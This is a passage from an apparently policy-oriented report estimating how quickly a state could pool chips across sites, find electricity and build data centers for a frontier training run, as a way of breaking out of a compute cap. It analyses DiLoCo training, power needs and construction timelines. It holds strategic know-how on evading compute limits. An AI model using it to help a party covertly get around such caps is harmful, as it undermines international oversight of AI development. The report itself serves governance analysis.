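| One dedicated pair of fibers, 1,000 km | 51.2 | 0.32 seconds | 3% |
| Business internet connection | 0.01 | 27 minutes | about 15,000% |

Over the dedicated fiber, the 165-day run would take 170 days. Over the internet connection it would take 67 years.

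A faster cluster needs more bandwidth between sites. A million chips would finish the calculation in 1.08 seconds, so the same pair of fibers would add 30 percent to the run time. Ten pairs would cut that to 4 percent. A mixture-of-experts model also needs more bandwidth relative to the amount of calculation, because the sites exchange gradients for all its parameters, not just the active ones.

### When more chips stop helping

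A larger batch only makes the gradient more accurate, so the benefit of adding data fades past the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite this approximation:

progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, each update makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch size raises that to two thirds, so twice the computation yields only a third more progress per update.

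Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimate how large a run can get before moving data, within chips as well as between them, starts to lower utilization. For a three-month run on H100-generation technology, the limit is about 1e28 FLOP. Above about 1e31 FLOP, the run can't finish in three months however many chips it has. The example targets of 5e26 and 5e27 FLOP are both below 1e28, but in their formula that limit scales with the square of the time available. A million H100-equivalents would reach the lower target in 16.5 days, and for a run that short the limit drops to about 3e26 FLOP, so by this calculation the run would lose some utilization.

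The limit is probably too low, however, because the formula assumes batches of 4 million tokens. The limit rises with the square of the batch size, so batches of 63 million tokens, as used for DeepSeek-V3, would raise it about 250-fold for a model that uses all its parameters. They would raise it about 14-fold for a mixture-of-experts model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, which uses one parameter in 18. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the formula accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

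Above the limit, adding chips speeds up training only if the bottleneck is bandwidth rather than delay. In that case, ten times as many chips train roughly five times as fast.

### Epoch's study of 23 linked data centers

Epoch AI has analyzed a much larger hypothetical case, in which a 4,800 km ring of fiber joins 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The data centers use ten gigawatts in total and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run requires 5e28 FLOP, which would take about 100 days at 30 percent utilization with 8-bit arithmetic.

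Epoch AI estimates the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published experiments. At that batch size, the run needs 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. Each update requires an exchange of about 1.15 million gigabits. This takes 190 milliseconds over links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Together, these delays come to about 220 milliseconds per update and lengthen the run by less than 5 percent, even if the chips do no computing during the exchange.

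The result depends heavily on the batch size. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, the sites would have to exchange gradients after every 0.27 seconds of calculation, and the run would take about 80 percent longer. Training on more data allows larger batches, but no developer is known to have trained with a batch of a billion tokens.

The network is cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for about 240 switches per site. Building the data centers would cost $90 billion, and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

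A state in a hurry could find it harder to obtain the parts than to pay for them. The ring needs about 5,500 switches and 345,000 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light. Each link has 7,500 channels, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at either end. If foreign suppliers stopped deliveries, the state might not find that many transceivers in time. The trillion-parameter model needs far fewer, since one pair of fibers carries 64 channels and uses 128 transceivers. A shortage would therefore threaten a giant network like Epoch AI's much more than a link between two or three existing sites.

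### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites without fast links can exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of updates, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
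4. An algorithm uses the average, along with the direction of earlier changes, to update the shared model. Every site receives the result and starts again from step 2.

Over the business internet connection in the example above, two sites would train for 90 minutes and then spend 27 minutes exchanging data. The run would take 30 percent longer, instead of about 150 times as long. If the sites sent 4 bits per parameter, the exchange would take under seven minutes and add about 7 percent.

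The method changes how the model learns, so it can also make the result worse. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. With eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model and 500 updates between exchanges, perplexity was 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) With 64 copies, perplexity fell only to 14.96, although training used eight times as much compute as with eight copies.

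*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how much higher the loss, or prediction error, was than in ordinary training for models of different sizes. The table shows the results.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
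| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and in tests of larger models, with 4 and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training. But a single copy trained with DiLoCo's extra averaging step had a lower loss than two copies at every size in the table, so this doesn't mean that splitting the run between copies helps.

Making up for a 1.1 percent higher loss would take about 25 percent more compute, at the rate seen in the same experiments. There, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by 5.4 percent. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the compute.

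DiLoCo originally stopped training while the sites exchanged all their parameters at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed it to send a few layers at a time, at only 4 bits per parameter, while training continues. In a test with two copies of a billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, the loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training, and the copies exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. In a simulation of training a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips were calculating 95 percent of the time with a link of at most 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 300 gigabits per second to achieve this.

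*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), however, reports an attempt to reproduce only the overlap between training and communication, without sending the layers separately. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way broke down after about 900 updates with one set of settings and about 500 with another. A state would have to get many such choices right on its first large run.

### Sites that don't wait for each other

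In both versions of DiLoCo, a failed or slow site still delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't have to wait for every site. A central program collects part of the model from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can copy the current model from another site when it returns.

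Tests of the method used eight copies of models of up to 9 billion parameters. One test simulated the failures of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, which is close to the failure rate per GPU in Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs. With the new method, the chips did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure and 27 percent for ordinary training that couldn't. A model with 5 billion parameters scored an average of 69.8 on text benchmarks with the new method and 69.7 with ordinary training. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

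The method can also combine chips of different speeds. In a test with two generations of Google's TPUs, the slowest copies ran 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added further variation. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when every copy had to wait and 100 percent of the time without that requirement, with similar benchmark scores. The test didn't cover combining Nvidia and Huawei chips, which a country like China would have to do. Those chips use different software and sometimes different number formats. A simpler solution is to give slower sites a smaller share of each batch.

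### Engineering cost or unproven method

Developers have already trained large models at more than one site. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to *multicluster training*, a technical reference page. Each group of 4,096 TPUs held one copy of the model, and the groups used ordinary data parallelism. For Gemini 2.5, Google split training among several buildings. Epoch AI thinks the buildings were close together and the run took between 5e25 and 5e26 FLOP, so the run may have reached the lower target. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

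The largest training runs in which sites rarely exchange updates are much smaller than frontier runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have under the same conditions. The largest pretraining runs over the internet had reached only 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP by the end of 2025, around a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

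Epoch AI's study and the Gemini runs suggest that joining large sites mainly takes extra engineering work. Nobody has disclosed a frontier run across distant sites, but developers may not have needed one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros thought in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that training at a single site was approaching its limits, yet two years later OpenAI still trained GPT-6 Astra at one site. Companies prefer a single large site because it is simpler. A state in a hurry has to use the sites it already has, so it has more reason to accept the complications of joining them.

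The first view seems right for a few large sites with dedicated fiber. Ordinary data parallelism computes essentially the same updates there as it would at one site, so the state's problems are mainly bandwidth and reliability. Low-communication training at many small sites is still unproven at the frontier. Since a cap would rule out full-scale tests, a state that relied on this method would discover any problems during the dash.

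### Values for the estimate

Pooling efficiency is the amount of useful training that chips do when spread over several sites, as a share of what they would do at a single site. The estimator multiplies it by utilization. The values below are judgments. The run times are for training with 5e26 FLOP on 300,000 H100-equivalents, a run that would take 55 days at a single site.

| Sites | Case | Pooling efficiency | Run time (days) |
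|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 large sites, dedicated fiber | High | 95% | 58 |
| 2 to 8 large sites, dedicated fiber | Middle | 90% | 61 |
| 2 to 8 large sites, dedicated fiber | Low | 80% | 69 |
| About 100 small sites, ordinary connections | High | 50% | 110 |
| About 100 small sites, ordinary connections | Middle | 35% | 157 |
| About 100 small sites, ordinary connections | Low | 15% | 367 |

For a few large sites, the high value is based on Epoch AI's figure of a 5 percent slowdown. The middle value allows for failed links, and the low value is for the case where the state has to fall back on DiLoCo with eight copies of the model.

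The values for small sites are much less certain. Epoch AI extrapolates from results for eight copies to estimate that training with 10,000 would need six times the compute, though it calls this extrapolation naive. The same calculation for 100 sites gives about 2.4 times the compute, or 41 percent efficiency. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, spent seven minutes exchanging data after every 38 minutes of training. A similar delay would lower the efficiency for 100 sites to about 35 percent. A frontier model could need less extra compute, since the extra share shrank as model size increased in the experiments.

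Many small sites couldn't take part, because DiLoCo requires each site to hold a full copy of the model. The parameters and optimizer state of a trillion-parameter model take up 12 terabytes at 32-bit precision, which would fill the memory of 150 H100s before training began.

Pooling helps most when no single site is large enough. Adding a second site of 300,000 chips at 90 percent efficiency would shorten the run for the lower target from 55 to 31 days, so it is worthwhile only if it delays the start by less than 24 days. For the higher target it would save about 245 days, which leaves much more time to lay cables and install equipment.

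Small sites are more useful for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. They can generate attempts at tasks using a copy of the model that is a few updates old, then send back the text without exchanging gradients. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, used more than 800 machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model, and the machines generating text used four times as much compute as those doing the training. A state could therefore pretrain at a few large sites and leave much of the text generation for reinforcement learning to the small ones.

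## Finding enough electricity for the chips

Chips that share a fast network still need enough electricity to run at the same time. A million H100s need about 1,450 megawatts, while the largest training runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts, according to a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that Latitude Media describes.

### From chips to megawatts

The chips use less than half of this electricity. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The server's total is higher because it also contains processors, memory and fans. The building needs more power for cooling and loses some converting the voltage. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment.

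power = chips × rated power per chip × server multiplier × PUE

Epoch AI uses a server multiplier of 1.82 and an average PUE of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in 2023. For 100,000 H100s:

100,000 × 0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.14 = 145 MW

The estimate of 1.45 kilowatts per H100 leaves out the switches between servers and assumes average rather than hot weather. For sites with newer Nvidia chips at peak operation, Epoch AI adds 14 percent for equipment outside the servers and uses a PUE of 1.4. With those two values, an H100 would need 2.03 kilowatts.

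But servers also draw less than their rating. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-H100 server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model, and at most 8.48 kilowatts in a stress test. At 7.92 kilowatts per server, each H100 would need 1.58 kilowatts even with the switches and peak cooling included, so 1.45 kilowatts is a reasonable round figure.

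Newer chips do more work per watt. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, a rack of 72 GB300s needs up to 142 kilowatts. That is up to 1.97 kilowatts per GPU. The table assumes that each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a GB200 does.

| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1 million, with switches and peak cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
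| H100 | 1.45 kW | 145 MW | 1.45 GW | 2.03 GW |
| GB300 | 0.90 kW | 90 MW | 0.90 GW | 1.26 GW |

Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts provides a check on the last column. That is 1.5 kilowatts for each of about 20 million H100-equivalents. This figure falls between the column's two values, as expected, because the estimate allows for peak cooling.

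### Power drawn while chips wait

A cluster at 35 percent utilization uses far more than 35 percent of its full power. The server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and 4.68 when its GPUs were active 36 percent of the time, which is already 59 percent of what it drew when they were active 93 percent of the time. (This activity is the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, not the share of peak speed.)

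As clusters grow, each chip's power use falls much less than its training speed. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained the same small model on 128 and then on 2,048 H100s. Each chip trained 37 percent more slowly on the larger cluster because it spent more time waiting for data from the others, but its power fell by only 6 percent, from 658 to 620 watts. The larger cluster therefore used 50 percent more chip energy for the same amount of training. *From Chips to Grids*, by interface, adds that cooling, networking and power conversion also keep drawing power when chips are underused. For 100,000 H100s, multiplying 145 megawatts by 35 percent utilization would give 51 megawatts, less than half of what they would need.

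The supply also has to cover the highest draw, and the draw rises and falls sharply during training. *EasyRider* (2026) explains that the chips calculate nearly in step and then all pause to exchange data, so the draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 megawatts to 7 within milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with the 6 percent fall in average power that Fernandez and colleagues measured, which would have been roughly 30 percent if their chips had dropped to a fifth of full power whenever they waited. The difference probably depends on how the software handles the exchange, since a chip that is moving data isn't idle. Large swings can destabilize the grid, and grid companies have turned down some new data centers because of them. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply in each rack that evens out the swings.

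### Running, moved and stored chips

Chips that are already running in a data center need no new electricity supply, because the state is only changing the work they do. They will probably draw more power, since AI data centers use on average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, but the site's power connection can already carry the full load. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that developers often keep training and serving in separate facilities. A site that has only served users may need added equipment to smooth the swings in power draw that training causes.

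Moving chips to one place is harder, because their electricity doesn't move with them. Suppose a state has 10,000 H100s at each of 100 sites. Each site already supplies its chips with about 15 megawatts, so the country has enough power for all of them. If the state moves the chips to a single new site, that site needs 1.45 gigawatts, along with new lines, a substation and large transformers to deliver it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that training at this scale can overwhelm local equipment designed for ordinary factories.

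Moving the chips to a single site is more likely to be worthwhile for a larger training run. At the 35 percent pooling efficiency assumed for about 100 small sites, a million H100s would take 47 days to reach 5e26 FLOP where they are, compared with 17 days at one site. A state is unlikely to build a gigawatt substation in the 30 days saved. For 5e27 FLOP, a single site would save about 300 days, which might be enough time to build one.

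Chips in storage need their own electricity supply unless the state switches off older chips and installs the stored ones in their place. A 100-megawatt site that holds 69,000 H100s could instead power GB300s equivalent to 111,000 H100s, but it would need liquid cooling for the GB300 racks. Cooling also limits the use of ordinary data centers. They commonly supply 10 kilowatts per rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which is just about enough for one H100 server. A thousand such racks have enough electricity for 70 racks of GB300s, but lack the pipes and pumps to cool them.

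### Chips waiting for power

Some companies have chips they can't run. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that he was short of "warm shells," meaning buildings with power, rather than chips. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him as warning of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," though he didn't say how many.

In August 2026 the Guardian reported on internal Microsoft documents that listed about 2.2 million installed AI chips. According to Arab 48's *نقص الرقائق يثير تساؤلات بشأن توسع الشركات في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the company's statements implied about 10 gigawatts of data centers, enough for 6.4 million chips by the estimate of experts the Guardian consulted. At the same ratio, 2.2 million chips would use 3.4 gigawatts. The difference may come partly from unfinished sites and partly from chips that Microsoft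 runs for OpenAI but that aren't listed in the documents. Microsoft said the estimates rested on false assumptions but didn't say which. The documents cover only installed chips, not those in storage. Still, this suggests that converting a company's announced gigawatts into chips may give a number two or three times too high.

Amazon is the clearest case in 2026 of chips waiting for electricity. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) describes an October Business Insider report that Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion worth every month, and was keeping some in warehouses until their sites had power. Assuming a rack costs $4 million, $3 billion buys 54,000 GPUs, and Amazon needs another 120 megawatts each month to run them. Amazon called it good practice to keep finished hardware near where it will be installed. IBTimes UK points out that the report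 doesn't show that all the new racks are idle.

Nobody has published a total for chips in storage. The power shortage had not ended by November 2026. Singh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data center developers will be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, a third of what they need. Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026) reports that Microsoft spent $5 billion less than planned in one quarter because other companies' sites were late. It also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Microsoft decided to stop renting older Nvidia chips from Oracle. A government looking for chips that already have power could start with chips like these.

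### Where more power could come from

The quickest way to get electricity is to divert it from other users. AI accounts for a few percent of American consumption, according to Epoch AI, compared with 12 percent for air conditioning and 8 percent for lighting. About 72 percent of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so they would need about 22 of the 30 gigawatts needed worldwide. A million H100s would use 7 percent of those 22 gigawatts, or well under half a percent of the country's electricity. A government could free that much by switching off other AI chips, paying factories to close for a few months, or asking households to use less.

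The freed power still has to reach the chips, so a large user's existing connection is more useful than the same number of megawatts scattered over a region. The biggest American battery factories draw 115 megawatts, and the first phase of TSMC's chip plant in Arizona will draw 200, according to Works in Progress. Those connections could power 79,000 and 138,000 H100s, respectively. A closed smelter or steelworks would be better, if its lines and transformers are intact, because no one would have to stop work.

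Grids also have spare capacity outside their busiest hours. CFR reports that a Duke University study found the United States could connect roughly 100 gigawatts of new data centers without new power plants or lines. Latitude Media stresses that this depends on large users cutting their demand when the grid is under strain. The 100 gigawatts is more than three times what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, and far more than Epoch AI's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for an American national project. But the study looks at whole regions and doesn't show much about whether a given substation could take another gigawatt.

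Training suits this arrangement because a run can stop at a checkpoint and continue later. Commercial data centers usually promise customers 99.982 percent availability, or 1.6 hours of downtime a year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*. A state project could accept much lower availability. If the grid cut off its power 2 percent of the time, a 165-day run would take about three and a half days longer, plus the time lost in restarting.

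New equipment takes much longer to get, at least for companies that wait their turn. The emergency values in the table are judgments.

| Source | Commercial lead time | Time for an emergency state project |
|---|---|---|
| Power diverted from other users | Rarely possible | Days to weeks |
| An existing factory's connection | Months | 1 to 4 months, mainly for cooling and wiring |
| Large transformers | 2.5 to 5 years | Weeks to months if the state takes one already built |
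| Large gas turbines on site | About 3 years | Several months if the state takes ones already built |
| New power plant connected to the grid | 4 years or more | 1 year or more |

NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says waits for transformers have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years. Root.cz's *Microsoft chce do roku 2032 viac než strojnásobiť kapacitu dátových centier* gives an average of up to 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for some types. The figures may differ because they cover different sizes of transformer. The three-year figure for turbines comes from The Power Bill, a little-known publication, though Latitude Media also reports a backlog of orders. New power plants also wait for permission to connect to the grid. Works in Progress puts the median wait at under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months more recently.

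Most of a three-year wait for a transformer is time spent behind other customers' orders, and a government can skip ahead of them. It could requisition a transformer meant for another data center, or a spare that a utility keeps for emergencies. It can't do this indefinitely, because the number of finished units is limited and utilities need their spares.

Gas turbines alone also handle the sudden swings in a training run's power demand poorly, so *A Phased Development Framework* recommends combining them with energy storage. Batteries can smooth the swings and supply a site during the busiest hours of the day. Running a million H100s for four hours would take 5.8 gigawatt-hours of storage. Batteries don't generate electricity, so they can't replace a supply that is missing for months.

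### The United States and China

China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to Delaware Valley Journal. Most of that was wind and solar power, which isn't available all day, but 54 gigawatts were coal and gas. At the end of 2025, China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents on its soil. Its own chips are probably less efficient than Nvidia's, but even at 2.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the H100 figure, the whole stock would need less than 6 gigawatts. That is about a tenth of the coal and gas capacity added in 2024. Much of the new capacity serves growing demand, but electricity is still unlikely to limit a Chinese dash.

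The Chinese government can also redirect power more easily. State-owned companies run nearly all of the grid, and provinces have rationed industrial power before. During a drought in August 2022, Sichuan ordered most of its factories to stop work for days. China is also the largest producer of transformers and switchgear, as NYU DRI notes. In a dash of its own, the United States would presumably lose access to Chinese supplies when it needed them most.

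In the United States, hundreds of private and public utilities sell the power, and states regulate them. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order plants to run in an emergency, and in 2025 the Department of Energy used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closure. The law exists to prevent shortages, so an order that cut off other customers to supply a data center would probably end up in court. By November 2026, governors or governors-elect in nine states had also promised or imposed a pause on new data centers, according to a count cited in Freedom Bunker. Those pauses would hinder building a new site but not switching an existing one to a different task.

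### Whether power is the binding limit

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. That is hard to dispute for commercial growth, since Amazon has chips in warehouses waiting for power. But the shortage is mostly of grid connections. Works in Progress says the problem is linking data centers and power plants to the grid, not a lack of energy, and Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, likewise asks whether the grid can deliver power to the right place at the right time.

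Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This suggests that companies can get electricity, though they seem to get it late and at a higher price.

Unlike commercial growth, a breakout starts with chips that a state already has, and most of those are probably running somewhere and so already have electricity. CSIS is concerned with expanded capacity, which a breakout aimed at matching the frontier may not need. Networking and the government's willingness to shut down other services probably matter more in that case than electricity. Electricity becomes the limit when a large part of the stock is in storage, or when the target is high enough to justify moving chips to one site.

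An invented state has a million H100-equivalents. Of these, 200,000 are H100s running at sites that supply 290 megawatts. The other 800,000 H100-equivalents are GB300s stored in warehouses, and running them would take 720 megawatts. By day 60 the state can take over a factory's 150-megawatt connection, enough for 167,000 H100-equivalents. By day 180 it can add 300 megawatts from requisitioned turbines and transformers, enough for another 333,000. The table assumes 35 percent utilization and leaves out preparation, pooling losses and any delay not caused by a lack of power.

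| Plan | H100-equivalents in use | 5e26 FLOP finished | 5e27 FLOP finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the running chips | 200,000 | Day 83 | Day 827 |
| Start on day 60 | 367,000 | Day 105 | Day 511 |
| Start on day 180 | 700,000 | Day 204 | Day 416 |
| Start at once, add chips as power arrives | 200,000, rising to 700,000 | Day 72 | Day 336 |

The usable stock never reaches a million, and doubling the GB300s in the warehouses wouldn't change any figure in the table. For the lower target, the state should start with the chips it is already running. For the higher target, it would finish sooner by waiting for power than by using only those chips, but starting at once and adding chips later saves another 80 days, provided that engineers can stop the run at a checkpoint and restart it on a larger cluster.

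The state could also replace its H100s with stored GB300s. The same 290 megawatts would then run 322,000 H100-equivalents instead of 200,000, and reaching the lower target would take 51 days instead of 83. If the H100 sites have no liquid cooling, the swap would save time only if the state could install it in under 32 days.

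## Housing, moving and connecting the chips

Besides electricity, chips need a building, cooling and a network, and engineers have to install and test them before a training run can start. In a breakout, a state could skip most of this assembly work for chips that already run in large data centers, but not for chips in storage or at small sites. The best evidence of how long the work takes comes from the companies that have built large clusters since 2023.

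### Ten large clusters

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for seven American and three Chinese sites. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. Some chip counts are converted from H100-equivalents. The last column gives the date by which all the listed chips were running, though several sites are still growing.

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Start | First operation | All listed chips |
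|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 | Apr 2024 | Aug 2024 | Jul 2025 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jun 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | Nov 2026 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1.3 million | 818,000 | 1,037 | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | Oct 2026 |
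| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 300,000 | 770,000 | 676 | Apr 2022 | Sep 2025 | Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 300,000 | 769,000 | 636 | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | Jun 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 180,000 | 446,000 | 369 | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 160,000 | 123,000 | 221 | Mar 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 112,000 | 81,000 | 170 | Oct 2023 | Jun 2025 | Aug 2026 |
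| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 210,000 | 32,000 | 169 | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 |

The median time from the start of work to first operation is about 16 months. Colossus 1 took less than four months, while Prometheus took 41. Much of that spread comes from differences in what was already on the site and in how "operation" is defined.

| Site | What existed at the start | Evidence of operation |
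|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | A vacant appliance factory | Company statements, cooling equipment |
| Colossus 2 | A warehouse | A company filing, cooling equipment and turbines |
| Abilene | A 200 MW substation | Company announcements, images |
| New Carlisle | Farmland | Finished roofs, later confirmed by Amazon's chip count |
| Prometheus | A business park, no building for the first phase | Finished equipment, infrared video of warm roof vents |
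| Fairwater Atlanta | Land on another company's campus | Images, a company statement |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | No building | A company statement |
| VNET | No building | Finished structure plus an assumed three months |
| Horinger | No building | Fans turning on the cooling towers |
| Zhangbei | Probably some of the buildings | A connected substation, new chillers |

None of these sites is known to have had its chips on hand when work began. At Abilene, the first racks arrived about a year after land clearing started.

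Sources can differ a good deal on when construction started and finished. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 16 months for the same buildings, from land clearing in February 2024 to operation in June 2025. At Abilene, the builder, Crusoe, announced in September 2025 that the first phase of two buildings was live. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only one of them as running then, because trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the other. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, while others wait until a cluster comes online.

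### Why Colossus was so fast

Musk initially heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*, so xAI looked for a vacant building and chose a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. On September 2, 2024, he announced that 100,000 H100s were online there after 122 days. Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) describes this as the time "from conception to completion," but the search for the building must have come earlier. The figure is otherwise plausible, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first construction to April 24, 131 days before the announcement.

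Sources agree less on how long xAI took to double the cluster to 200,000 chips. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* repeats the company's claim of roughly 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the 200,000th chip to February 2025, which means the doubling took 168 days.

It is also unclear whether the first 100,000 chips formed one cluster. They stood in four halls of 25,000, and in technical notes on the system Lockwood mentions rumors that the halls were not designed to run together. By February 2025 xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, so any such problem was temporary.

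Colossus 1 is a poor guide to average construction times because xAI used an existing building and didn't wait for a full grid connection. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and their power supply, xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines on the site, although the original permit was for 15. A company that builds one site quickly may also be slower elsewhere. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends*, which follows 138 projects by satellite, found that Meta had the fastest single project but that its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's.

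The record is more useful as a lower bound. xAI had money, a suitable building, a cooperative chip supplier and a strong reason to hurry, and a state would be fortunate to have all four at once. Finke's four-month notice period matches this case, presumably because Finke had it in mind. A state that needed a new building would typically take about four times as long.

The bound applies only to a new cluster of around 100,000 chips in a building that needs conversion. An empty data center that already has power and cooling could be ready sooner.

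### Chips per day

Dividing the number of chips by the number of days taken gives a rate, which is 820 a day for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus. Most such rates include construction time, so they understate how fast crews can install chips once a hall is ready.

| Work | Chips | Days | Chips per day | H100-equivalents per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first half, as reported | 100,000 | 122 | 820 | 820 |
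| Colossus 1, installation alone, as reported | 100,000 | 19 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Colossus 1, second half, as reported | 100,000 | 92 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Colossus 1, second half, Epoch AI's dates | 100,000 | 168 | 600 | 600 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 | 233 | 470 | 1,190 |
| Abilene, racks for the first building | 50,000 | about 90 | 560 | 1,400 |
| New Carlisle, first seven buildings | 500,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |
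| VNET, first four buildings | 160,000 | 616 | 260 | 200 |

The 19-day figure comes from Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Epoch AI's dates give some support to a figure of about that size, since they show 75,000 chips coming online in the 22 days before Musk's announcement, or about 3,400 a day.

At 820 chips a day, a project in one building would need more than three years to install a million. A state could finish in 122 days by running ten such projects at once, if it could find ten suitable buildings and enough electricians, pipefitters and network technicians. Newer chips also let crews add computing power faster. Crews at Abilene installed fewer GPUs a day than xAI's crews did over 122 days in Memphis, but added more computing power a day.

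### The first gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt 12 months after construction began, faster than any other site. Companies planned to take up to 3.6 years to build other large sites, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Three sites have since reached a gigawatt or come very close. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site's computing equipment at 946 MW in June 2026, 15 and a half months after land clearing, which means the whole site exceeds a gigawatt. Measured the same way, New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* describes a slower project in open country, where clearing began in December 2024 and Epoch AI expected the first phase to start operating in January 2028.

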